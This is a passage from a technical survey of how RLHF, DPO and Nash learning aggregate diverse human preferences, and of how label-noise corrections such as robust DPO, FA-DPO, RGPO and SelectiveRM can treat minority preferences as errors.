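Similar effects arise when the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from some distribution. A response's Borda count is then its chance of beating a response drawn from that distribution, so beating common responses counts for more. In the example, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws and A comes first if C makes up less, regardless of how the rest divides between A and B. Paraphrases can therefore change the ranking. If there is one copy of each response, adding three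 paraphrases of B lowers C's share from a third to a sixth and moves B from first place to second. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that standard Bradley-Terry learning has this weakness and proposes giving less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues caution that somebody must still decide when two responses count as similar.

Shirali and colleagues give a case that needs very little change. Two equally common types of people have Bradley-Terry preferences with these scores:

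| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 and 4. DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two split the rest evenly. If the third response's share is 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest instead. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

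To see whether realistic preferences are this sensitive, the same researchers used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups liked each answer option and calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions, about a fifth of the total, and the top option for 136. Half of the ranking changes required a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from equal sampling. The data are survey answers rather than comparisons of chatbot responses, and the estimates rest on an assumed model of choice.

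The result also depends on how the developer combines the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. Training on the same annotators' individual labels would put B first.

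### Is it a defect to rank the compromise first?

The main argument for the Borda count is that it takes account of more than people's top choices and favours responses that are broadly acceptable. In the example, everyone ranks B first or second. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, one that nobody ranks last may well be better than one that 40% rank last.

One objection is that this overrides a majority, which could be larger than in the example. By the same formula, 66% of people could prefer A to both alternatives and B would still rank first. Another objection is that broad acceptability favours bland answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly want a long summary, one third strongly want a short one, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. DPO ranks the medium summary first, although the long and short summaries both have higher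 average scores. The medium summary beats each of the others in only 50.3% of comparisons, but a weak KL penalty could magnify that small margin.

Average welfare, the average value that people get from a response, is not enough to choose between A and B. Here are two ways the people in the example might value the responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: larger group | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
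| Case 1: smaller group | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Case 1: average | 0.60 | **0.94** | 0.20 |
| Case 2: larger group | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: smaller group | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Case 2: average | **0.60** | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Both cases produce exactly the same labels, but choosing B is right in the first and loses more than three quarters of the achievable welfare in the second. In the second case, the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, yet Bradley-Terry learning does not rank the responses by average value. This illustrates a proposition by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

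The same paper explains where the difference comes from. The Borda count scores a response by its position in each person's ranking rather than by how much the person values it, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. The researchers imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority may need this information to afford college. Learning from comparisons would favour leaving it out. But the researchers also warn that giving full weight to intensity could be dangerous, because it lets the people with the most extreme preferences decide. Whether it is worse to ignore intensity or to give it full weight depends on the application, and I don't think any theorem about reward models can settle it.

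A less debatable problem is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the larger group in the example claims to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops from 0.70 to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. Just over a third of the group misreporting would be enough for A to win. Paid annotators who judge one pair at a time have little reason or opportunity to coordinate, but users who know their feedback trains the product might.

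### What pooled choices cannot reveal

In general, no algorithm lets a developer who wants to maximise average welfare recover it from the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always pick the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of noisy choice models, including Bradley-Terry.

Noisy choices do contain some information about intensity, since a person with a strong preference contradicts it less often. Pooling destroys this information. Suppose 32% of people favour response A by 4 points and 68% favour B by 1 point, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The pooled probability of choosing A is

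$$0.32 \times 0.98 + 0.68 \times 0.27 \approx 0.50,$$

and A is better on average by about 0.6 points. Swapping the names A and B gives a population in which B is better by the same amount, but the pooled probability is still 50%. Infinitely many anonymous labels could not tell these populations apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking does match average value if individual values differ from the average by independent random amounts with the same distribution for every response. Random errors of judgment may fit this condition, as may tastes that vary equally and independently across responses. Disagreement that is larger for some responses does not fit, and neither do group preferences that link several responses. The assumption is therefore least plausible for the kinds of systematic disagreement that developers most need to worry about.

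Methods that train for the worst-off group need a further assumption that makes groups' scores comparable. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves the labels unchanged. But it can change which group is worst off, and so which response is best for the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores rank responses independently of such shifts.

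Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. With two labels per person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people differ on each pair and use that estimate to approximately correct DPO. Halpern and colleagues report that, under additional assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of types in the population.

An exact correction for DPO is possible if one person of every type labels every pair, but it wastes most of the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with $\Delta_u$ for the amount by which type $u$ favours A over B,

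$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose A})}{P(\text{all types choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big).$$

The unanimous pairs therefore reveal the sum of the differences, and so the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the model directly can converge to the optimum for the average score only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree. If five types each chose at random, only one pair in sixteen would be unanimous.

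In a test of the unanimous-pairs method on the HH dataset, with three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, the experiment redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators would have to be asked many times, so the result supports the theory but understates the labeling work required. The paper also suggests training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but requires several models.

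### How much welfare can be lost

A method may get close to the best response even when that response is impossible to identify. Gölz and colleagues measure how close with distortion, which is the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average welfare.

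The researchers assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $u$ is that person's own value. The number $\eta$ is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose what they value more. They consider one prompt at a time, with a finite list of responses and unlimited data. If each person gives a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

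$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

for every number of responses. When $\eta$ is about 4.6, a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, and $D$ is 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose labels contain no information. For instance, 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. At this $\eta$, every comparison splits evenly. The special response is worth 0.19 on average and the others 0.08, but a method can only guess which one is special, and it will nearly always guess wrong when the list of responses is long.

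Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It skips fitting scores and looks directly for a model whose responses have at least a 50% chance of being preferred to those of any other model. If necessary, the model chooses randomly among several responses. For the circular preferences from earlier, it gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. In the 60–40 example, it always picks A.

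The guarantee follows from a bound on the logistic curve. For any two responses,

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,\big(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \frac12}{\eta},$$

where $\bar u$ is average value. Let $x$ come from the Nash model and $y$ from the best possible model. On average, the left side is at least zero, so the best model's welfare is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash model's, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals $D(\eta)$. The proof for the Borda count needs a bound of this kind twice, which gives $D(\eta)^2$, or about 5.5 when $\eta$ is 4.6. The true worst case for the Borda count is somewhere between 2.34 and 5.5, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

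Nash learning still does worse than the Borda count for some populations. With the first set of values in the 60–40 example, Nash learning chooses A and loses about a third of the achievable welfare, while the Borda count picks the best response. With the second set, the Borda count loses over three quarters of the achievable welfare and Nash learning loses none.

The gap widens once the KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference. Take $\eta = 4.6$ again and three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose 95% of people value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0, while 5% value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. About 70% of people would choose $a$ over $b$, and the average value is 0.21 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$. But if $c$ makes up 98% of the responses that annotators see, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on how often they beat $c$. Response $b$ does so 5.9% of the time and $a$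 only 5.1%, so $b$ gets the higher score. This matters when the reference model almost never produces $c$, because a limit on the KL divergence then keeps $c$ rare and training favors $b$ over $a$.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $\eta$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed $\eta$. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both situations. The exponential result requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's own output. This is a serious risk when the responses in a dataset come from other models. The researchers leave open how large RLHF's distortion can get when annotators compare the reference model's own responses.

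They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the ranking may depend on which models meet. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds more circularity in the votes than chance would explain, which is some evidence that a single score doesn't fit them. The paper proposes that this happens because people compare some pairs more attentively than others, which could produce circular results even if everyone wanted the same things. Disagreement between voters could also cause it.

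Distortion describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their method, which can give different groups different responses, reduced this to 1.08. It also extends the optimal guarantee to every group named in advance, but it requires knowing which groups a user belongs to.

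### Small datasets and limited reward models

Finite data also add random error. In the 60–40 example, 20 independent labels per pair would put A ahead of B by chance about a fifth of the time, and 100 labels per pair about 3% of the time. The finite-sample bounds of Gölz and colleagues shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people, and they get worse when some responses rarely appear. Extra comparisons from the same people help only up to a point. With ten equally common responses, for example, the main error term stops shrinking at 100 comparisons per person, and only new people reduce it further.

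Real datasets seldom have 20 labels for any pair. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses to a prompt, which covered every pair among them, but many datasets have only one pair per prompt. That is too little for a meaningful Borda count for each prompt, so the reward model has to infer scores from similar prompts and responses. As a result, it can't set each response's score independently.

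This can break a basic property of voting rules, that if everyone prefers one response to another, it should rank higher. Suppose a reward model can use only length, so that its score is a constant $\theta$ times the number of words. In the 60–40 example, let A have 900 words, C 200 and B 100. Majorities prefer A to the much shorter B and C, while everyone prefers B to the slightly longer C. The comparisons with A dominate the loss because their length differences are much larger, so the best $\theta$ is positive and C scores higher than B, even though everyone prefers B.

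Halpern and colleagues present a general theorem that, for Bradley-Terry and many other losses, some features and populations make the best linear score reverse a unanimous preference. They add that later work extends the result to richer reward models. These proofs construct special cases, and a modern reward model uses far more information than length, so reversals this blatant may be rare. Still, Lin and Brown's result that a shared preference for safety survives pooling may not hold for a reward model that cannot represent the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour well.

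## Do corrections for random label noise work on systematic disagreement?

Pooled training treats every label as correct. A common alternative is to assume that some labels are errors and correct for them. This works well if the errors have the form the correction assumes. But systematic disagreement can look exactly like error in the data, and correcting for it can then make a divided population appear unanimous.

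### How robust DPO undoes random flips

The standard correction is robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). It assumes that each comparison has a clean label and that the dataset records the opposite label with a known probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half and the same for every comparison. Let $\ell_A$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair if A is the preferred response, and $\ell_B$ the loss if B is. When the recorded label is A, robust DPO replaces $\ell_A$ with

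$$\tilde\ell_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and when it is B, the two letters swap places. If the clean label is A, the recorded label is A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_B = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell_A = \ell_A.$$

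The new loss on noisy labels therefore equals the old loss on clean labels, on average. In statistical terms, it is unbiased.

Now suppose a share $p$ of the clean labels favours A. The recorded share is $q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging the robust loss over the recorded labels also gives $\ell_A$ this weight, so robust DPO trains the model as if the share were $p$ instead of $q$.

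An older correction, label smoothing, has the opposite effect. Eric Mitchell's version for DPO (2023) uses the loss $(1-\varepsilon)\ell_A + \varepsilon\ell_B$ when the recorded label is A, which keeps the model from becoming too confident in any single label. The table shows the effect of both methods on a 60–40 split.

| Assumed flip rate | Share for A under robust DPO | Share for A under label smoothing |
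|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 52% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, robust DPO treats every minority label as an error. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, ordinary DPO trains the model to answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Robust DPO instead pushes the probability of B toward zero.

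The correction distorts the size of the majority, which changes how strongly the trained model favours the winner, but it doesn't reverse the majority. It subtracts the same number from every share and divides by the same number, so a response that wins 51% of its comparisons still wins after correction. Under the ideal conditions that produce the Borda count, the ranking of responses also stays the same, as long as a best fit exists.

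A best fit may not exist if $\varepsilon$ is too high. When 70% of labels favour A and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the corrected share for A is 150%, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the score difference grows. A pair with only one label has a recorded share of 0% or 100%, so any positive $\varepsilon$ causes the same problem if the model can fit each pair separately. Robust DPO therefore relies on labels from similar pairs to limit the score difference on each one.

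### One label per comparison cannot reveal the error rate

Robust DPO's correction preserves minority preferences when it uses the right $\varepsilon$, which is hard to choose. For example, if 60% of people prefer A and everyone misclicks 10% of the time, 58% of the recorded labels favour A, and robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ recovers the 60%.

Suppose that in one population, 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B and nobody makes mistakes. In another, everyone prefers A but records the wrong answer 40% of the time. If a new annotator labels each comparison, both populations produce independent labels that favour A with probability 0.6. No method can tell the populations apart from these labels, however many it has, because the labels have the same distribution. But the first population's labels need no correction, while the second's need a correction with $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

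Collecting several labels from the same person on repeated or similar comparisons helps tell the two populations apart, as with the split and undecided populations earlier. Asking more people about each comparison doesn't help by itself, because the distribution of votes is the same in both populations even with ten annotators.

Asking annotators the same question twice can help estimate $\varepsilon$. If they have firm preferences and their mistakes are independent, they contradict themselves with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The 25% inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found in other language tasks would imply $\varepsilon \approx 0.15$. That would correct a 60–40 split to about 64–36, a much smaller correction than treating everyone in the minority as mistaken. The estimate is rough because annotators may remember their first answer, and some self-contradiction comes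 from people who have no firm preference.

Asking an annotator the same question again cannot distinguish a stable preference from a stable mistake. An annotator who has learned the wrong dosage of a drug will choose the wrong answer every time. Finding this kind of error requires information from outside the annotator pool, such as a reference work or a set of trusted labels.

### When the error rate depends on the item

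Annotators probably make more errors on long or technical answers than on short ones, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates this rate by logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the language model, and the scores the model implicitly gives them. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model.

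To test FA-DPO, the researchers used a second logistic model to choose which labels to flip. With 40% of the labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 ratings, a small language model picked the right response in 51.9% of unaltered test pairs after ordinary DPO and in 70.8% after FA-DPO. Robust DPO reached 47.7%, worse than guessing, though it had beaten ordinary DPO when 10%, 20% or 30% of labels were flipped. A uniform correction is poorly suited to errors that concentrate in certain comparisons because it can never reverse a wrong majority.

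FA-DPO can reverse a recorded majority, which makes it riskier when people really disagree. Each comparison has two unknowns, the share $p$ of people who prefer A and the flip rate $\varepsilon_x$, but only the recorded share can be observed. If 60% of the recorded labels favor A, it could be that 60% of people prefer A and no labels were flipped, or that everyone prefers B and 60% of the labels were flipped. The paper's proofs don't remove this ambiguity. One shows that training recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are known, and another shows that the estimated flip rates converge if the clean preferences are known. In practice, the method has to learn both at once.

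The assumption that flips depend on the chosen features keeps the estimates separate. Length is a natural feature to choose for finding errors, but it was also the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. If a sizeable group of annotators dislikes long answers, their labels depend on length just as errors do in FA-DPO's model. The FA-DPO experiments don't address this case, because the researchers added artificial flips after removing the UltraFeedback pairs with similar ratings.

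### What the theory of noisy preferences guarantees

Even without a correction, a model can learn correctly from noisy labels if there are enough of them. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a version of this for a family of losses that includes DPO. They consider two kinds of noise. In the first, labels flip independently with probability $\varepsilon$. In the second, annotators are uncertain, so their choices vary around a single true reward and become more random as the two responses get closer.

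The theorem applies to a simplified problem. Prompts fall into two clusters of embeddings on a sphere, and each prompt has one of two single-token responses as its correct answer, depending on the cluster. Training stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has moved far from its initial value, which is closer to normal practice than training until the loss stops falling. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability

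$$\text{risk} \le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The risk is the share of new comparisons on which the model favours the wrong response. The embeddings have $d$ dimensions, $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, $N$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a constant. The $O$ term shrinks as the dataset grows, so training on a large dataset can tolerate a flip rate $\varepsilon$ close to one half. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$. Going from 10% to 40% flips therefore takes about 16 times as many examples.

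The bound depends heavily on how well separated the clusters are. With 512 dimensions, as in the paper's simulations, the exponent is about −102 for $\gamma = 2$ but only −0.75 for $\gamma = 1/8$, where the bound guarantees very little. Llama models trained on statements expressing an attitude or its opposite followed the same pattern. As more labels were flipped, accuracy held up longer for willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties who cannot communicate) than for the desire to remove safety precautions. The two kinds of statement had well-separated embeddings for the first attitude but not for the second.

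When annotators disagree systematically, the theorem's risk measures how often the model departs from the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first answer to every prompt in a cluster and 40% prefer the second. The labels look like clean labels flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and with enough data the model favours the majority's answer almost every time. Its risk is then close to zero, even though 40% of people would reject its choice.

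Im and Li expect the theorem to extend to flip rates that vary between examples, with the average rate replacing $\varepsilon$. That is reasonable if the rates don't depend on content. But suppose half the prompts are medical, and annotators mislabel 60% of those and none of the rest. The average flip rate is 30%, yet a model that can tell which prompts are medical will learn the wrong answer to most of them. The same thing happens when disagreement depends on the topic, because the model learns the preferences of whichever group supplies most of the labels on that topic.

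### Scoring annotators by how often they agree

Datasets with several labels per comparison allow a different approach, which is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a method called RGPO, based on a 1979 technique by Dawid and Skene for estimating observers' error rates. It assumes that each comparison $i$ has a hidden true preference $T_i$, which can be A, B or a tie. For each annotator $j$, a table $C^{(j)}$ gives the probability of every vote for every true preference. Starting from initial guesses, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes how likely each true preference is given the votes,

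$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{votes}) \propto b_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote and $b_t$ is how common preference $t$ is overall. It then updates each annotator's table to fit these probabilities. An annotator's reliability is the average probability of voting for the true preference. RGPO drops the comparisons it considers ties and gives the others more weight in training when reliable annotators agree about them.

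In a small example, five people judge the same comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer. Three prefer longer answers and two prefer shorter ones, and each follows this taste 90% of the time. Starting from majority votes and ignoring ties, the algorithm would label the longer answer as better every time, and would give the first three people a reliability of 0.9 and the other two a reliability of 0.1. Because a reliability of 0.1 means someone is nearly always wrong, their vote becomes strong evidence for the opposite answer. When all five vote according to taste, the two votes for the shorter answer therefore count in favour of the longer one, and the odds that the longer answer is better are $9^5$, or about 59,000 to 1. The method's measure of consensus, which runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0.03 with equal weights to 0.64, which passes for substantial agreement even though the annotators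 are split 3–2.

Most dissent is probably narrower than this. If length matters in only a fifth of the comparisons and the two people otherwise vote like the rest, their reliability is 0.74, which looks unremarkable. But on the comparisons where they dissent, the odds are still about 90 to 1 in favour of the majority's answer. A single set of error rates per person cannot represent someone who is generally reliable but has different tastes on one kind of question.

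Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer. Their estimates suggest that few MultiPref annotators dissent on everything. Most of the 227 annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the researchers attribute the lowest scores mainly to people who had labelled very little. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so they used each label's position in the record instead. Rating patterns differed between positions, but if several people shared a position, its score mixes them.

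RGPO's main effect on these datasets was to leave out more comparisons as ties. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29% in MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. The model therefore learns nothing from many contested comparisons, rather than learning the majority's choice. RGPO's consensus weights matter less, because the scaling formula never reduces a comparison's weight below one half.

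Performance generally improved. After DPO on MultiPref, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates it was 35.8%, so they account for most of the gain. A Qwen model improved slightly on the same benchmark but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on another, Arena-Hard. Neither benchmark measures whether the models satisfy people with minority tastes.

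### Discarding suspicious labels

Other methods judge the labels without considering who gave them. SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, works with labels for single responses, such as helpful or unhelpful. It matches each recorded label $r_i$ to one or more of the reward model's predictions $\hat r_j$ at a cost of

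$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are embeddings of the two texts and $\ell$ is the loss from predicting $\hat r_j$ when the label is $r_i$. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. The method finds the cheapest way to match a fixed fraction of the data and ignores the rest, so a label that contradicts the predictions for similar texts is likely to be left out.

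SelectiveRM could discard a minority's labels as if they were noise. If 60% of the labels on a certain kind of answer are positive and 40% are negative, the model will tend to predict positive, and the negative labels will match its predictions poorly. SelectiveRM keeps a fraction of the labels equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. With an estimate of 40%, it could discard every negative label and keep every positive one.

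The evidence for the method comes from artificial errors. Pan and colleagues chose three datasets with little estimated noise, flipped 20% of the training labels and compared the predictions with unaltered test labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which rates how harmful responses are, the mean squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057 with the method. The method also had a lower error than 15 other noise-handling methods on all three datasets. But random flips are unusually easy to spot because they are scattered among similar texts. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the noise looks like a systematic pattern, as systematic disagreement does.

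Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to clean preference data on four datasets with no artificial errors added. They trained a Llama model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The best method removed every comparison in which most of six public reward models preferred the rejected response. It raised the average score on all four datasets, for instance from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

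Removing the labels worked better than reversing them on all four datasets, and on PKU-SafeRLHF reversing them cut the score to 3.18. If the labels had simply been wrong, reversing them should have worked at least as well, because it keeps more data. The researchers also read 50 of the comparisons that the vote had marked in HelpSteer2. Some had correct labels, and many had no clear winner because the prompt was poor, such as a bare greeting or a vague question.

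This is a good reason to remove such comparisons rather than reverse them, but it doesn't show that the cleaned data represent people better. The vote removes annotators' choices that conflict with existing reward models' rankings, and another reward model then scores the result. If public reward models generally score thorough answers higher, for example, removing the labels of people who prefer brief ones would raise the score. The cleaned models also did better when GPT-4o judged them, and its judgements agreed well with those of humans on a sample of 50 prompts, so the gains probably aren't only an effect of the scoring model. But agreement with a few human judges is weak evidence about a minority's preferences. Yeh and Li note that, without a ground truth, they cannot measure how many good labels a method removes.

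In the same experiments, robust DPO without any cleaning scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH. The chosen flip rate or other settings could explain this, as could a mismatch with the real noise, but the result is a reason not to assume that a proof about random flips will carry over to real labels.

### Is 39% of a major dataset noise?

Pan and colleagues also estimate how noisy existing datasets are. Their highest figures are 38.97% for Anthropic's HH dataset (125,334 suspect labels out of 321,600) and 47.77% for SHP, which is based on votes for Reddit comments. If the HH figure were an error rate, it would justify using robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.39$, a drastic correction that would turn a 61% majority into unanimity.

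The researchers found these errors with Cleanlab, a software tool that flags recorded labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. They did not check the labels or ask annotators again, so the figure is a rate of disagreement between people and a classifier. The paper does not identify the classifier.

Even a perfect classifier would produce such flags when people disagree. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the best possible prediction is a 60% chance of A, and a rule that flags the less likely label will flag the 40% of labels that favor B. A poor classifier also produces many flags, since random guesses would contradict half the labels in a balanced dataset, which is not far from the 47.77% for SHP.

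The researchers also probably treated each HH response as a separate example, labelled either chosen or rejected, since HH's training set contains 160,800 comparisons, exactly half the number of labels in the estimate. An excellent response can still lose to a better one, so a classifier given only one response at a time would contradict many correct labels. The other three datasets in the estimate rate responses individually, which avoids this problem, and Cleanlab flagged only 1% to 6% of their labels. This contrast suggests that much of the 38.97% comes from the method, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

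Some of the flagged labels in HH are surely errors, and Im and Li cite other work that estimates the noise in HH at above 25%. But HH has one label per comparison and no annotator identifiers, so we cannot tell from the data how many of the flagged labels are mistakes and how many are minority preferences.

### When there is a right answer

The case for noise correction is much stronger when someone could, in principle, check the answer. If two responses give different solutions to an equation and 40% of annotators choose the wrong one, those annotators are mistaken. A model that learns the 60–40 split has learned something false, so it is right to correct the split to unanimity. Reliability scores are also more meaningful here, since an annotator who keeps choosing wrong solutions deserves less weight. Huang and colleagues contrast mathematics and code, which usually have objective answers,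 with the open-ended tasks that make up most preference data.

When answers can be checked, a developer can also estimate $\varepsilon$ by verifying a sample of the labels and counting the errors. A uniform correction is justified only if those errors are spread evenly, but people often make the same plausible mistake. If most annotators choose the wrong solution to a certain kind of problem, robust DPO will reinforce that choice, and Dawid and Skene's method may score the few who chose correctly as unreliable. When a computer can test the code or calculate the sum, replacing the labels with its results is safer than correcting them statistically.

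Many comparisons depend partly on checkable facts and partly on taste. For example, one answer to a medical question may give the wrong dosage, while the other is blunt about the risks. An annotator who prefers the first answer may have missed the wrong dosage, which is an error, or disliked the bluntness, which is not, and a single label doesn't show which. If developers asked about accuracy and overall preference separately, they could correct mistakes about accuracy without overruling anyone's preference.

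## How can a small clean set repair a large unreliable one?

Asking annotators again cannot expose a mistake they make consistently, but comparing their labels with a clean set can. A clean set is a small set of labels that the developer treats as trustworthy, perhaps because experts checked them. The developer can use it to estimate how the large set errs, and then correct the large set. Alternatively, the developer can use the large set to narrow the possible answers to a short list, and then use the clean set to choose one. With both methods, the developer follows the clean set wherever the two sets conflict. This makes sense if the annotators made mistakes, but it is much harder to justify if they simply have different tastes.

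### One table of flip rates

An early method of the first kind is Gold Loss Correction, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) for ordinary classification tasks, such as recognising images. With two possible labels, A and B, a first classifier learns to predict the recorded labels in the large set. The method then runs this classifier on the clean examples labelled A and takes the average probability it gives to B as an estimate of how often a true A is recorded as B. In the same way, it estimates from the clean examples labelled B how often a true B is recorded as A. Finally, a second classifier learns to make predictions that fit the recorded labels once these error rates are applied to the predictions. It also trains on the clean labels, without correction.

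One test used film reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped the rest at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. The average error across these rates was 25.2% with Gold Loss Correction, 36.9% with training on the clean labels alone and 49.2% with no correction. Much of the gain comes from high flip rates, where the clean set shows that most labels are wrong, so the method can treat them as evidence for the opposite label. When 25% of the labels were clean, the method's lead over training on the clean labels alone shrank from 11.7 points to 3.7.

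If people disagree, the method can go wrong even when the clean set matches the large one perfectly. Suppose that in every comparison 60% of people prefer one response, which is equally often A and B, and that both sets record the choices of randomly chosen people. Two people then agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. On clean examples labelled A, the first classifier gives B an average probability of 48%, so the method estimates that 48% of the labels are flipped. With that flip rate, even unanimous preferences would produce only a 52–48 split, so unanimity is the closest fit to the recorded 60–40 split. The clean labels in the training data counteract this, but there are few of them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the assumption behind their estimate holds if each example has a single true label, which is roughly the case for most of their data.

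### Separate flip rates for every text

One table of flip rates is also too crude if labels are wrong more often for some texts than for others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate rates for each text. Like the group's earlier SelectiveRM, it uses labels for single responses, such as a like or a dislike, instead of comparisons. Each text $x$ (a prompt and a response) has a hidden true preference $r^*$ and a recorded label $r$, both either 0 or 1. The flip rate $\mu(x)$ is the probability that a true 1 is recorded as 0, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that a true 0 is recorded as 1.

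A neural network starts with guesses $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ for every text. The method uses them to correct each recorded label:

$$\hat r^* = \frac{r - \hat\nu(x)}{1 - \hat\mu(x) - \hat\nu(x)}.$$

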